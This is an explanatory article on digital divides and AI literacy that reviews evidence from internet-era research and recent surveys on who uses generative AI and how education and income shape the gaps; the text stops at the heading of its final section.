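# Digital divides and AI literacy: who can use generative AI well, and what that means for inequality

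## What a digital divide is and what AI literacy means

A digital divide is a lasting difference between social groups in access to a digital technology, in skill with it, or in what they gain from it. Scholars began using the phrase in the late 1990s, as computers and the internet spread. They now apply it to generative AI, software such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that produces text, images or code on request. AI literacy is the ability to understand, use and critically judge AI systems. The two ideas have become linked because most people in rich countries can already use a chatbot for free, which makes skill an obvious possible reason why some of them get more out of it than others.

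Imagine two tenants who each get a letter announcing a rent increase and open the same free chatbot. One is an office manager who uses it most days. She pastes in the letter, names her city, asks which rules limit an increase, and sees that the answer gives a notice period without a source. She looks up the period, finds that the chatbot was wrong, and sends the landlord a reply with the correct one. The other tenant left school at sixteen and has tried a chatbot twice. He types a six-word question, gets a fluent answer based on another country's law, and pays the increase.

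The second tenant could use the chatbot too, but a tool open to almost anyone can still widen inequality if people like the office manager get most of the benefit. It could also narrow inequality. The office manager could probably have found the rule without a chatbot, whereas the second tenant had no other adviser, so a slightly better answer would have been worth more to him than to her.

### Three levels of divide

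Researchers sort digital divides into three levels. First-level divides are gaps in access, such as who has an internet connection. Second-level divides are gaps in skill and kind of use, and third-level divides are gaps in the benefits people get. The numbering follows the order in which researchers turned their attention to these gaps, a history that Van Deursen, Helsper and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Compoundness and Sequentiality of Digital Inequality*.

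For generative AI, the first-level divide is mainly a difference in adoption. In 2025, 49.0% of people in the EU with a higher-education qualification had used a generative AI tool in the past three months, against 22.3% of people with at most lower secondary schooling, according to Eurostat data analysed by Watanabe (2026) in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*. Few of the non-users lack a device. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) argue that where nearly everyone is online, the first-level divide is largely about willingness, meaning whether people expect the tool to be useful and manageable. Price still matters somewhat, because companies sell subscriptions as well as offering free versions. In *Who Did AI Leave Behind?*, Čavar, Brezovec and Dubreta (2026) asked 500 people in Croatia whether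 they agreed that they could afford such a subscription, at about 25 euros a month, and 56% disagreed.

Second-level differences appear among people who already use chatbots. Savoldi's team surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults in 2025 and found that users with some AI training were more likely to use chatbots to learn, produce content and get ideas. Use for company or for looking things up did not vary with competence. It is unclear whether training caused the difference, since people who sign up for training may already have had more ambitious plans.

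A third-level divide can open between people who use AI equally well. Suppose a bookkeeper and a warehouse worker both become skilled users. The bookkeeper saves five hours a week and takes on another client, while a chatbot can do almost none of the warehouse worker's tasks. *The Third-Level Digital Divide* (van Deursen and Helsper, 2015) found that people of higher social status benefited more from the internet because of what they achieved online, not because they used it more extensively. Equal adoption of AI would therefore be weak evidence of equal benefit. The third level also has the least evidence. The systematic review *Determinants of Internet skills, uses and outcomes* found that researchers had neglected it, and Savoldi's team measured the first two levels for chatbots but could only discuss the third.

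The same levels describe differences between countries. High-income countries have the highest rates of AI use. Yet *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites evidence that people in poorer regions more often picture AI as a tool for business and learning, while people in richer ones picture it helping them manage their lives. This casts doubt on any assumption that disadvantaged users are more likely to waste AI on entertainment.

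### What AI literacy covers

Long and Magerko (2020) reviewed 150 documents for *What is AI Literacy?* and defined AI literacy as a set of competencies for evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool at home and at work. Researchers still cite this definition. In Long and Magerko's view, learners need basic computer skills first but do not need to know how to program.

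Official definitions have since multiplied. On 13 February, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued a voluntary framework for training programmes that focuses mainly on generative AI and defines AI literacy as "competencies that enable individuals to use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly". The Department treats literacy as a baseline for every worker. Many jobs will need a higher level, which some employers call "fluency" or "proficiency", though others use those words as synonyms for literacy. The framework also lists digital skills, a device and broadband as prerequisites, so first-level gaps can cause a course to fail before participants start using AI.

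Four months later the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a framework for primary and secondary schools. The definition in the Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* covers attitudes as well as knowledge and skills, and the competences extend to bias, energy use and how AI systems shape opinion. Howell's (2026) *Advancing AI Literacy in the US Workplace*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the Labor Department's version "unashamedly instrumental" compared with such civic definitions. Howell means this as praise, arguing that workers who already use the tools need practical skills now.

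The three definitions differ, but four distinct abilities underlie them. The table matches these abilities to the definitions. The school competences come from the OECD / European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026).

| Ability | Long and Magerko | U.S. Department of Labor | OECD / European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what AI is | Tell technologies that use AI from those that do not | Know that outputs rest on statistical patterns and can be confidently wrong | Describe how AI systems perform tasks, without the common misconceptions |
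| Getting useful work from it | Communicate and collaborate with AI | Give context, write clear prompts, refine over several rounds | Direct a system to get feedback and improve results |
| Judging its output | Evaluate AI technologies critically | Check facts, gaps and logic | Accept, revise or reject an output |
| Knowing when not to use it | Decide when to rely on human skills | No content area of its own; appears within the areas on exploring uses and responsible use | Decide whether the task suits AI at all |

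A person can have any of these abilities without the others. Someone may write excellent prompts but still fall into over-reliance, which means accepting AI output that they should have checked or rejected. Someone else may understand how a language model works but not know what to ask it.

Knowing when not to use AI is particularly hard to measure. In *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, which announces the finished school framework, Rowe (2026) describes refusing or limiting AI as a choice that can be responsible and informed. A survey of adoption groups a nurse who never uses a chatbot because she wants to keep patient records out of it with a nurse who has never worked out how to open one. Knowledge of when not to use AI also goes out of date quickly. Long and Magerko wrote in 2020 that people were still better at most tasks involving creativity or the transfer of knowledge, and anyone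 who memorised that advice would misjudge today's chatbots.

### Measuring status and experience

Socioeconomic status is a person's position in society. Researchers usually measure it by education, income and occupation, and some also ask people to place themselves on a ladder from lowest to highest. Zhang, Rice and Wang (2024), in *College students' literacy, ChatGPT activities, educational outcomes, and trust*, measured it with seven questions in a survey of 947 American students who had all used ChatGPT. The answers about parents' education, family income, perceived class and position on a ten-step ladder formed one cluster. A second cluster contained the answers about whether the student was in the first generation of the family to attend college and how much of the college costs grants and loans covered. The correlation between the clusters was only 0.19, where 0 means no linear relation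 and 1 a perfect one. A student could therefore easily rank high on one and low on the other, and a study's ranking of students would depend on which cluster it used.

The choice of yardstick changes the size of a gap as well. In the Italian sample, 85% of graduates and 71% of non-graduates had used a chatbot in the past twelve months, a difference of 14 percentage points. Sorting the same people by socioeconomic status gives 86% for the higher group and 78% for the lower, about 8 points, even though that comparison leaves out everyone in the middle. (The respondents were volunteers, many of whom came through social media and newspapers, so these are not rates for Italy.)

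Education, income and occupation should be considered separately because they suggest different causes of the divide. Schooling may teach people to phrase questions and doubt answers, in which case training could help. Income may matter because subscriptions cost money, which a subsidy would address. Occupation may matter because office work includes many tasks a chatbot can do and because some employers supply the tool. In that case, neither training nor a subsidy would do much for a cleaner. Graduates tend to earn more and work at desks, so a raw education gap combines the effects of all three. Comparing people with similar pay and jobs helps, but it can also remove part of education's effect, because many of them got those jobs through their education.

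In a Dutch survey, Van Deursen and colleagues found that education and employment were linked to different uses of the internet. More educated people were more likely to go online for financial matters, work and courses, but not for buying and selling goods. People with jobs were more likely to buy and sell goods online and to use the internet for work.

Even a simple measure of education can mislead. Eurostat records the highest level a person has completed, so a seventeen-year-old still at school counts as having low education. In Czechia, 47.2% of the low-education group used generative AI in 2025, compared with 35.4% of the whole population. Watanabe suggests that pupils in the low-education group are a likely reason for the difference, but does not test this. The figure is therefore not good evidence that Czech adults with little schooling use generative AI more than other people.

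Prior experience with technology is a separate factor, and researchers measure it in several ways. Savoldi's team asked about five older language tools, including machine translation, voice assistants and writing aids. Van Deursen's team had people rate statements such as "I know how to bookmark a website" from 1 to 5. The Australian ADM+S Centre added questions about generative AI to a 2024 survey of more than 5,500 adults, including people who had never been online. The survey already covered internet access, affordability and digital ability. Self-ratings are easy to collect but partly measure confidence. Experience with older technology is also not a substitute for AI skill. In the American student survey, students who rated their AI literacy higher used ChatGPT more for their studies, but after controlling for AI literacy, those with higher general digital literacy used it less.

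### The chain from adoption to income

The worry that generative AI could widen inequality rests on four claims: better-off people adopt it more, use it more skilfully, gain more from it in time saved or better work, and earn more as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any of them could be false.

Surveys can show unequal adoption, but adoption gaps can close as late starters catch up. Tests and records of conversations provide evidence about skill, and this link fails if a tool that takes plain language is so easy to use that schooling hardly matters. Measuring unequal gain requires randomized experiments, which assign people by lot to work with or without AI. That link fails if AI helps weaker performers most, because the performance gap then narrows. Measuring effects on income requires labour-market data. A worker who drafts reports twice as fast may get a raise, or may simply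 get more reports to draft while the employer or the customer keeps the savings.

Even if chatbots help everyone who uses them by the same amount, regardless of skill, unequal adoption alone produces unequal gains. Disproving the link between skill and gains would therefore not settle whether chatbots contribute to inequality.

Van Deursen and colleagues tested a similar sequence for the internet, from skills to use to benefits, by surveying 1,101 Dutch people when 97% of the population was online. Skills were correlated with use, and use with benefits. The correlation between using the internet for education and earning a certificate that was otherwise out of reach was 0.71. The correlation between buying and selling goods online and the corresponding benefit was 0.49. These figures somewhat overstate the links, because the team gave a benefit score of zero to anyone who never did the corresponding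 activity, which built part of the correlation into the scoring. The survey was also taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show that one step caused the next. The outcomes included finding a job online but not income.

### Points, ratios and standard deviations

Studies that score people, by test or self-rating, often report differences in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how far individual scores typically lie from the average, so it helps show whether a gap is large compared with the ordinary variation between people. In the Croatian survey, respondents aged 15 to 24 rated their knowledge of AI tools at 3.37 out of 5 on average, and those aged 55 and over at 2.37. The standard deviation across the sample was 1.17, so the one-point gap is about 0.85 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average young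 respondent would rate their own knowledge higher than roughly four in five of the older ones.

A gap in adoption can be measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the EU figures, 49.0% of the more educated group used generative AI, compared with 22.3% of the less educated group. The difference is 26.7 percentage points, or about 27 people in every hundred. The ratio is 2.2, so people in the more educated group were a little over twice as likely to use it. When a technology is new, the percentage-point gap has to be small because hardly anyone in either group uses it, but the ratio can already be very large.

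In Malta, the choice of unit determines whether the education gap in generative AI use is larger or smaller than the earlier gap in internet use. In 2025, 71.5% of highly educated people there used generative AI, compared with 14.9% of those with low education, a gap of 56.6 points and a ratio of 4.8. In 2007, when about the same share of Maltese people were online as now use generative AI, the internet figures were 91.6% and 28.4%, a gap of 63.2 points and a ratio of 3.2. The AI gap is therefore smaller in points but about 50% larger as a ratio.

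## What earlier divides in computers and the internet showed

Well before anyone had a home computer, researchers were asking whether new sources of information, beginning with newspapers, help less educated people catch up or leave them further behind.

### The knowledge gap

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. It holds that as more news about a topic reaches a society, people of higher status learn about it faster than people of lower status, so the gap in knowledge grows even if everyone learns something. The researchers measured status by education and limited the claim mainly to science and public affairs. They did not expect it to hold for subjects such as sport or lawn care.

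Their most striking evidence came from four polls between 1949 and 1965 that asked Americans whether people would reach the moon. The share who expected it rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, but rose only to 38% among people with a grade-school education. News coverage of space grew enormously in those years, but schools also changed, the college-educated group became younger, and one of the four polls asked about the next fifty years while the others asked about the next twenty.

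A 1959 newspaper strike provided another test of whether educated people learn more from newspapers. If they do, the knowledge gap between them and less educated people should be smaller when there are no papers. In a community that had gone a week without its papers, college-educated people got 0.44 more answers right on an 11-question current affairs test than people with a high school education. In a nearby community that still had its paper, the difference was 1.08. That fits the hypothesis, but the second community was also better off, and nobody had tested either community before the strike.

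Tichenor and colleagues gave five reasons to expect a knowledge gap. Educated people read more easily, already know more about most topics, and have more acquaintances to discuss the news with. They also seek out more of it. Finally, news about science and public affairs appeared mostly in print, where publishers wrote for educated readers and dropped a story once it stopped being new. The last reason implies that a gap might close if publicity continued long enough for everyone else to catch up.

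### Why a gap can widen and then close

In July 1995 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published the first of four reports called *Falling Through the Net*. The third, from 1999, included figures that made the digital divide look alarming. According to NTIA's *Household Access*, 48.9% of households at the college-degree level had internet access at home in December 1998, against 3.1% of those with an elementary school education. The gap had grown from 36.6 to 45.8 percentage points in one year. *Falling Through the Net* mostly proposed widening access, through more competition to lower prices and public computers in schools and libraries.

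The next edition of NTIA's *Falling Through the Net*, published in 2000 and subtitled *Toward Digital Inclusion*, was more optimistic. The share of households with internet access at home had risen from 26.2% to 41.5% in twenty months. Among Black households it had more than doubled, from 11.2% to 23.5%, but the gap with the national average had widened from 15 to 18 percentage points. NTIA explained that rapid growth and a widening gap occur together when a technology follows an S-curve, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain.

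A worked example makes this clearer. Suppose two groups adopt a technology along the same logistic curve, the standard mathematical form of an S-curve, but one group is two years behind. The share of a group using the technology in year *t* is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8(*t* − *m*)))

where *m* is the year in which that group reaches 50%, and 0.8 is the growth rate per year. At this rate the number of users for every non-user multiplies by about 2.2 each year. For the followers, *m* is two years later than for the leaders.

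| Years since the leaders reached 10% | Leaders | Followers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 8 | 4.6 |
| 2.7 | 50% | 17% | 33 | 3.0 |
| 3.7 | 69% | 31% | 38 | 2.2 |
| 6.4 | 95% | 79% | 16 | 1.2 |
| 8.5 | 99% | 95% | 4 | 1.0 |

The gap in percentage points grows for almost four years, even though the followers are never more than two years behind and the ratio between the two groups falls throughout. A gap that widens early on is therefore poor evidence that a divide will be permanent.

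The size of the peak gap depends on the growth rate multiplied by the delay, so it is also a poor measure of how late the followers are. If both groups adopted twice as fast, with the same two-year delay, the gap would peak at about 66 points instead of 38, and then close sooner. A technology that spreads faster than the internet did could therefore show a larger peak gap without anyone waiting longer for it.

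Even though the gap in this example is temporary, the average follower gets two years less use in total than the average leader, whatever the growth rate. If early users get jobs or qualifications that they keep, the effects can outlast the gap.

The example also assumes that both groups end up at the same level. If the followers stopped at 70%, a gap of about 30 points would remain permanently. The Dutch communication scholar Jan van Dijk wrote in *Digital Divide*, a 2017 encyclopedia entry, that some researchers expect "normalization", in which nearly everyone gets access, while others expect "stratification", in which some groups always stay ahead with newer and more expensive technology.

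American internet use mostly normalized, but far more slowly than in the example. In 2000, 78% of college graduates were online, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026). High school graduates didn't reach 78% until 2015. Adults who had not finished high school had reached only 71% by 2019, the last year Pew reported them separately, so they were at least nineteen years behind college graduates. Age probably explains some of that delay, since older adults tend to have less schooling and also went online later. The gap between college graduates and adults who had not finished high school fell from 59 points in 2000 to 27 in 2019. By 2026, 99% of college graduates used the internet, compared with 93% of everyone with a high school education or less.

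Home broadband looks more like stratification, because nearly everyone got online somehow but many did not get the better connection. In 2026, 78% of American adults subscribed to home broadband, about the same as the 77% in 2021, and people with lower incomes and less education were still less likely to have it.

### From access to skill

As more people went online, some researchers began to ask how well they could use the internet. *Second-Level Digital Divide* (Hargittai, 2002) gave differences in online skill their name. In 2001, Hargittai recruited a random sample of 54 internet users from the suburbs of one New Jersey county. She sat behind each of them while they looked for five things online, and recorded whether they succeeded and how long they took. They could use a PC or a Mac and had no time limit.

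| Task | Success rate | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Music to listen to online | 94% | 1.6 minutes |
| Tax forms | 94% | 2.5 minutes |
| Local cultural events | 87% | 2.2 minutes |
| Art made by children | 85% | 2.1 minutes |
| A site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion | 61% | 3.8 minutes |

Half of the 54 participants completed all five tasks, and ten completed three or fewer. Even among those who found everything, times ranged from two and a half minutes to 30. The three teenagers averaged under seven minutes for all the tasks, while the three people over seventy averaged 24. People who had been online for two years or less completed 3.2 tasks on average, compared with 4.5 for those online for seven years or more. The newcomers were also about twelve years older, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of experience and age.

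The results for education were much less clear. Among people who were no longer studying, those with a graduate degree completed 4.4 tasks on average, those with only a college degree 3.8, and those with no degree 4.1. The last group had just eight people and was younger than the other two. The sample was also highly educated and came from a rich county, so it provides little evidence about people with little schooling. van Dijk nevertheless cites this study, together with later Dutch tests, for the claim that education is the most important factor in digital skill. The results from these 54 people do not support that claim, whatever the Dutch tests found. Hargittai did establish that people who all had access differed enormously in what they could do with it.

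Later work found the same variation within groups that people often treat as uniform. In *From Internet Access to Internet Skills*, Hargittai, Piper and Morris found considerable differences in know-how among older Americans. Hargittai also studied first-year college students and found that their skill and use of the web were linked to their parents' education, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly.

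Van Dijk first set out a theory to explain such differences in 2005. People's positions in society, such as their job, education or age, give them unequal resources. Unequal resources lead to unequal access to technology, which leads to unequal participation in work, politics and social life, which reinforces the original positions. He uses "access" to cover wanting the technology, getting it, learning to use it and using it. Motivation mattered a lot at first. In German and American surveys from around 1999, half of the people without a connection said they did not want one. By 2012, 96% of the Dutch population was motivated to have one.

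Van Dijk separates the skill of operating a device from the skills of finding, judging and creating content. Younger people are better at operating devices. In Dutch performance tests, middle-aged and older people did better at the content skills, provided they could operate the device well enough. So some people who seem unskilled may have good judgement that they cannot apply because they struggle to use the device.

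In some rich countries, less educated people came to spend more time on the internet than highly educated people did, though they used more of that time for entertainment, shopping and messaging. Van Dijk compares this "usage gap" with the knowledge gap and thinks it could matter more for inequality, because it covers what people do as well as what they know. The final steps of his theory concern benefits, the level of the divide with the least evidence.

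### What happened when children got free computers

Children with a computer at home do better at school, but their families also tend to have more money and education. Economists who compared American teenagers with and without home computers found a gap of more than 10 percentage points in school enrolment, which shrank to 1.4 points after they accounted for family income, parents' education and other background. To isolate the computer's effect, researchers needed cases where chance largely determined which families got one.

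A Romanian government programme offered low-income families a 200-euro voucher for a computer, which by 2007 was enough to buy a basic one. In 2008 the government ranked 52,212 eligible applicants by income per family member and gave vouchers to the poorest 35,484. The cut-off fell at about $27 a month, and no applicant knew in advance where it would be. Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital*, compared children just below the cut-off with children just above it, whose families were almost equally poor. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

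Winning a voucher raised computer ownership by more than 50 percentage points, and the children used a computer for three to four more hours a week. Their grades in maths, English and Romanian fell by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical pupil from the middle of the class to around the 37th percentile. Their scores on a test of computer skills rose by about the same amount, and there were signs of improvement on a test of abstract reasoning. The Ministry of Education had produced 530 multimedia lessons for these computers, but few parents reported having any educational software. The children mostly played games, and there was some evidence that they did less homework and reading. Grades fell less where parents had rules about homework, but this is only weak evidence that the rules helped, because those parents may differ in other ways.

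*Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement* (Fairlie and Robinson, 2013) reports a randomized experiment in California with 1,123 pupils, mostly aged 12 to 14, who had no computer at home. Of these, 559 were given a refurbished computer worth $400 to $500, with no training. The rest had to wait until the end of the school year. By then, 81% of the pupils given computers and 26% of the others said they had one. The pupils with free computers used one for about 2.5 more hours a week, split between schoolwork, games and social networking.

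The free computers had no measurable effect on pupils' grades. The estimated change was −0.02 on a four-point scale, with a plausible range from −0.10 to 0.06. Some families in the comparison group had bought a computer during the year. Adjusting for that would roughly double these numbers, but even the most favourable figure would be well short of the difference between a B and a B+. Test scores, attendance and computer knowledge did not change either. The experiment measured results within one school year, and only 42% of the pupils with free computers had internet service at home, so it cannot show what several years with a good connection would do.

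The two studies reached different conclusions about whether a home computer harms schoolwork. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized experiments, suggests that home computers may have been more of a novelty in Romania. Californian pupils' access to computers at school could also explain why their computer skills did not improve. A free computer did not help poor children catch up in class in either country.

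The founders of One Laptop per Child designed a cheap laptop for children in developing countries and hoped that pupils would take it home and involve their families. Fairlie and Robinson report that only 40% of pupils in Peru took theirs home, partly because some principals and parents feared that nobody would replace a lost or broken one. A randomized evaluation by Julian Cristia and colleagues found no improvement in maths or language after about fifteen months. The long-term follow-up, *Laptops in the Long Run*, covered 531 rural primary schools over ten years. It found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or going to university, although pupils became better at using computers. Teachers had received some training but made little use of the laptops in class.

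These results are about children, who had little immediate reason to use a computer productively. Malamud (2019), reviewing the research, argues that parents need to supervise children's use because children may not choose the activities that build their skills. An adult with a report to finish has such a reason, and the evidence from workplaces is different.

### Who gained at work

In 1993 the economist Alan Krueger found that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15% more than otherwise similar workers who did not. Well-educated people were more likely to use computers, and he estimated that the spread of computers could explain a third to a half of the 1980s growth in the financial return to education. If he was right, teaching more people to use computers should have raised their pay.

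John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 1997 with German data that recorded which other tools people used in their jobs. Computer users in Germany earned a similar premium, but so did people who used pencils, calculators or telephones, or who sat down while they worked. Skill with a pencil is not a plausible reason for higher pay. Pencils are common in well-paid jobs, and the same could be true of computers. Computer skills may still have value, but comparing the wages of users and non-users cannot reveal how much. The same problem affects any claim that workers who use AI earn more because of it.

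There is better evidence from Norway about a later technology, broadband. In the 2000s a public programme extended broadband across the country, but because its budget was limited, some places got it years before others. Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad used these differences in timing to see what happened to workers and firms as broadband arrived. This largely avoids the pencil problem, because workers did not get broadband by being the sort of people who get good jobs. It does assume that places that got broadband early would otherwise have followed the same trends as the rest.

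The researchers found that broadband raised the wages and productivity of skilled workers, broadly those with more education, and worsened the prospects of unskilled workers. They think this happened because broadband helped people do complex, non-routine work, such as analysing information and solving problems, and replaced some of the routine work that less educated people did. Better connections or computer courses would not have closed this third-level divide.

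### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several of these patterns are already visible with generative AI. People with more education are more likely to adopt it, as they were with the internet. People with similar access also differ in how well they use it. Beckman, Apps and Howard (2025), in *The GenAI divide among university students*, surveyed 194 students and sorted them by their digital and AI literacy into novice, cautious and enthusiastic users. They warn that universities could repeat earlier digital divides. The survey covered what students understood and intended to do, so it doesn't show whether the enthusiastic users will learn more or earn better marks.

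There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison. A chatbot accepts ordinary language, which removes much of the difficulty people had in Hargittai's study. Someone who in 2001 could not find a site comparing candidates on abortion can now type the question as they would ask it aloud. If van Dijk is right that older people often have good judgement but trouble with the controls, they could benefit a lot. Two of the five reasons behind the knowledge gap also become weaker, because a chatbot can rewrite a difficult answer in simpler words and can explain a topic long after newspapers have stopped covering it.

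Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can try a chatbot for free, whereas a Romanian family needed a government voucher to buy a computer. The delay between early and late adopters could therefore be much shorter than it was for the internet, which some groups of Americans took up fifteen years or more after others. Paid subscriptions could still produce a divide like the one in broadband, with nearly everyone using a basic version and better-off people using a stronger one.

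The biggest difference from earlier technologies is that generative AI can supply some of the skill a person lacks. A word processor did not help a bad writer decide what to say, and broadband in Norway mostly carried information to people who already knew how to use it. A chatbot can draft a letter or work through a calculation, which could make it most valuable to people who could not do these things themselves. Controlled experiments have tested this by giving the same tasks to people of different education and ability.

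That help still depends on what the user already knows, which is consistent with the argument of Tichenor and colleagues. People who know something about a subject are more likely to think of asking about it. A tenant who has never heard of a legal limit on rent increases has no reason to ask a chatbot what the limit is.

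## Surveys of who uses generative AI

In June 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked a national sample of adults whether anyone in their household had used an AI tool in the past two months, and for which of seven purposes. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026), a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, analysed 7,209 of the responses. After weighting, 57.1% of respondents lived in a household that had used AI. The three most common purposes were finding facts (36.0%), brainstorming (23.4%) and help with work projects (21.4%).

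| Group | Household use | Adjusted difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Respondent's education** | | |
| No college | 41.9% | (comparison group) |
| Some college or associate's degree | 55.4% | +8.1 |
| Bachelor's degree | 70.6% | +14.7 |
| Graduate degree | 79.7% | +25.8 |
| **Household income** | | |
| Under $25,000 | 39.2% | (comparison group) |
| $25,000 to $34,999 | 42.9% | +3.9, within random error |
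| $35,000 to $49,999 | 44.9% | +5.0, within random error |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | 56.7% | +14.9 |
| $75,000 to $99,999 | 59.2% | +12.8 |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 66.4% | +16.0 |
| $150,000 or more | 76.3% | +20.9 |

The raw gap in AI use between the most and least educated groups is 38 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest income groups is 37. Because education and income overlap, Ford and Ford used a regression to estimate the gap for each while holding the other constant, along with the respondent's age, sex, race, remote working and whether they live in a metropolitan area. Education and income each still predicted whether a household used AI. A graduate degree added 26 percentage points to the estimated likelihood, and an income of $150,000 or more added 21.

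The adjusted education figure could be too low, because adjusting for remote working, which alone adds 12.7 points, removes some of education's own effect. It could also be too high, because Ford and Ford had no other measure of occupation, and some of the 26 points probably reflects the kind of work graduates do. The "no college" group also combines people with different rates of use. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), which splits the same survey more finely, puts household use at 46.1% where the respondent had a high school diploma and 29.6% where the respondent had not finished high school.

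Ford and Ford conclude that the divide is "a human capital problem, not an access problem". They point out that use barely differs among households with incomes below $50,000, where money for devices and connections is tightest, and that living in a metropolitan area makes no clear difference, other things being equal. This is a fair argument against treating broadband as the main obstacle, but a weaker argument that money doesn't matter, since a high income adds 21 points. The Census Bureau also ran the survey online, so it probably missed many of the people for whom access is the problem.

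Measuring use by household may also distort the gaps between individuals. If a warehouse worker's daughter uses ChatGPT for her homework, the worker counts as living in a user household, which could make the education gap look smaller than it is. The income gap may look larger than it is, because a household with two or three earners has a higher income and also more people who might have tried a chatbot. Ford and Ford did not adjust for household size.

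### How many purposes people use it for

The second regression covers only the 4,564 respondents in households that used AI, and models how many of the seven purposes they reported, which averaged 2.4. Respondents with a graduate degree reported about 26% more purposes than otherwise similar respondents without any college, or roughly half a purpose more. Income made no clear difference until $150,000, above which households reported about 16% more. Education therefore predicts both whether a household uses AI and how widely it uses it, while income helps predict whether a household uses AI but only weakly predicts how widely.

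(Ford and Ford give 23% and 15% for these two figures, because they read the model's coefficients directly as percentages. The model works on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of 0.228 means e^0.228, or 1.26, times as many purposes. The difference is small here but not for age. They report that users over sixty have about 54% fewer purposes than users under thirty, when the coefficient implies about 42% fewer.)

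The number of purposes people use AI for is a rough measure of engagement. A programmer who uses AI all day, but only for programming, has one purpose, while someone who has tried it once each for a poem, a recipe and a school essay has three. Ford and Ford warn that more use is not always better, since a student who hands every assignment to AI may learn less.

### Use at work

The education gap is wider for some tasks. In March 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau asked workers about 11 job tasks, and about 55% said they had used AI for at least one. According to the bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree or more had used it to interpret, translate or summarize information. The figure was 25% for workers with some college and 16% for those with a high school diploma or less.

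Among those who used AI at work, the gap was much narrower. Of the users with degrees, 75% had used it in the previous week, compared with 59% of those with a high school diploma or less. Much of the inequality therefore lies in whether a job involves AI at all. A paralegal has more documents to summarize than a roofer, and this survey can't show whether the roofer would use AI as much in the paralegal's job. The Bureau's definition of AI also included voice recognition and machine learning, so the figures cover more than generative AI.

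The Bureau asked people who had used AI at work that week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. The most common answer was one to two hours, given by 31%. Another 30% said three hours or more, 10% said AI saved them no time, and 3% said it made their work take longer. Respondents had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and these guesses may not be accurate.

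In June 2025, Alikhani, Harris and Patnaik surveyed 1,163 adults for Brookings, a think tank, about their use of generative AI at work and in private life. They used AmeriSpeak, a survey panel run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The EduLedger reported that 33% of those with at least a bachelor's degree used generative AI at work, compared with 12% of those with a high school education. For personal purposes, the figures were 67% and 46%. Both gaps are 21 percentage points, but the more educated group was 2.8 times as likely to use AI at work and only 1.5 times as likely to use it in private life. If the benefits of AI come mainly through jobs, the work ratio is more worrying.

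### Why surveys disagree about the size of the gap

In a January 2025 survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University found what it called "strikingly small" differences by income and education in who used large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Overall, 52% of American adults used them. The share was 53% among people with household incomes under $50,000, 48% in the middle income group and 57% among those with $100,000 or more. Use rose with education, but only from 48% to 58%.

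| Survey | Date | What counts as use | Less educated | More educated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | January 2025 | The respondent ever uses a language model | 48% (high school or less) | 58% (college degree) | 10 |
| Brookings | June 2025 | The respondent uses generative AI for a personal purpose | 46% (high school graduates) | 67% (bachelor's or more) | 21 |
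| Census Bureau, from Ford and Ford's figures | June 2025 | Anyone in the household used AI in the past two months | 42% (no college) | 75% (bachelor's or more) | 33 |

Sample size explains some of the difference. The Elon estimate comes from a survey of 939 people, according to The Decoder. If they split evenly into three education groups, random error could move the 10-point gap by about 8 points in either direction, and weighting would add to that error. Even then, the gap would be well below 33 points.

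The wording of the question also affects the results. Elon asked whether people "ever use" language models, which includes people who try one every few months, while the Census Bureau asked only about use in the past two months. If less educated users are more likely to be occasional users, Elon's broader question will show a smaller gap. Counting households instead of individuals may raise the Census figure, because one user is enough for a household to count and graduates often live with other graduates.

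But the two surveys also disagree about use by ethnicity. Elon found that 66% of Hispanic adults and 47% of white adults used language models. The Census data show the reverse, with 45.2% for Hispanic respondents and 57.1% for white respondents. A reversal that large suggests that the surveys reached different kinds of people. If the people in Elon's panel from hard-to-reach groups were unusually keen users of technology, its education gap would also be too small. The Census sample is more than seven times as large and comes from the Bureau's own list of addresses, so it deserves more weight on who uses AI. The Brookings figure of 21 points is probably closer to the gap between individuals.

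NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025), which compares surveys from April and August 2025, has chapters headed "AI Adoption Is Expanding Across Education Levels" and "Income Drives AI Adoption". Growth at every education level does not necessarily narrow the gap between them. Elsewhere, NORC says that people with a high school education or less engage less with AI both at home and at work. It suggests that exposure, confidence and whether people see AI as relevant to them may explain this better than resistance to technology.

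Figures from other rich countries fall in the same range. The EU gap of 27 points, which measures use by individuals over a three-month period, is between the Brookings and Census figures. The OECD's cross-country figure from January 2026 is about 21 points between the most and least educated groups. Differences between countries are far larger. Ford and Ford cite a web traffic study by Liu and Wang, which found that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to ChatGPT. Those data end in early 2024, when far fewer people anywhere used ChatGPT.

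### Whether the gaps are closing

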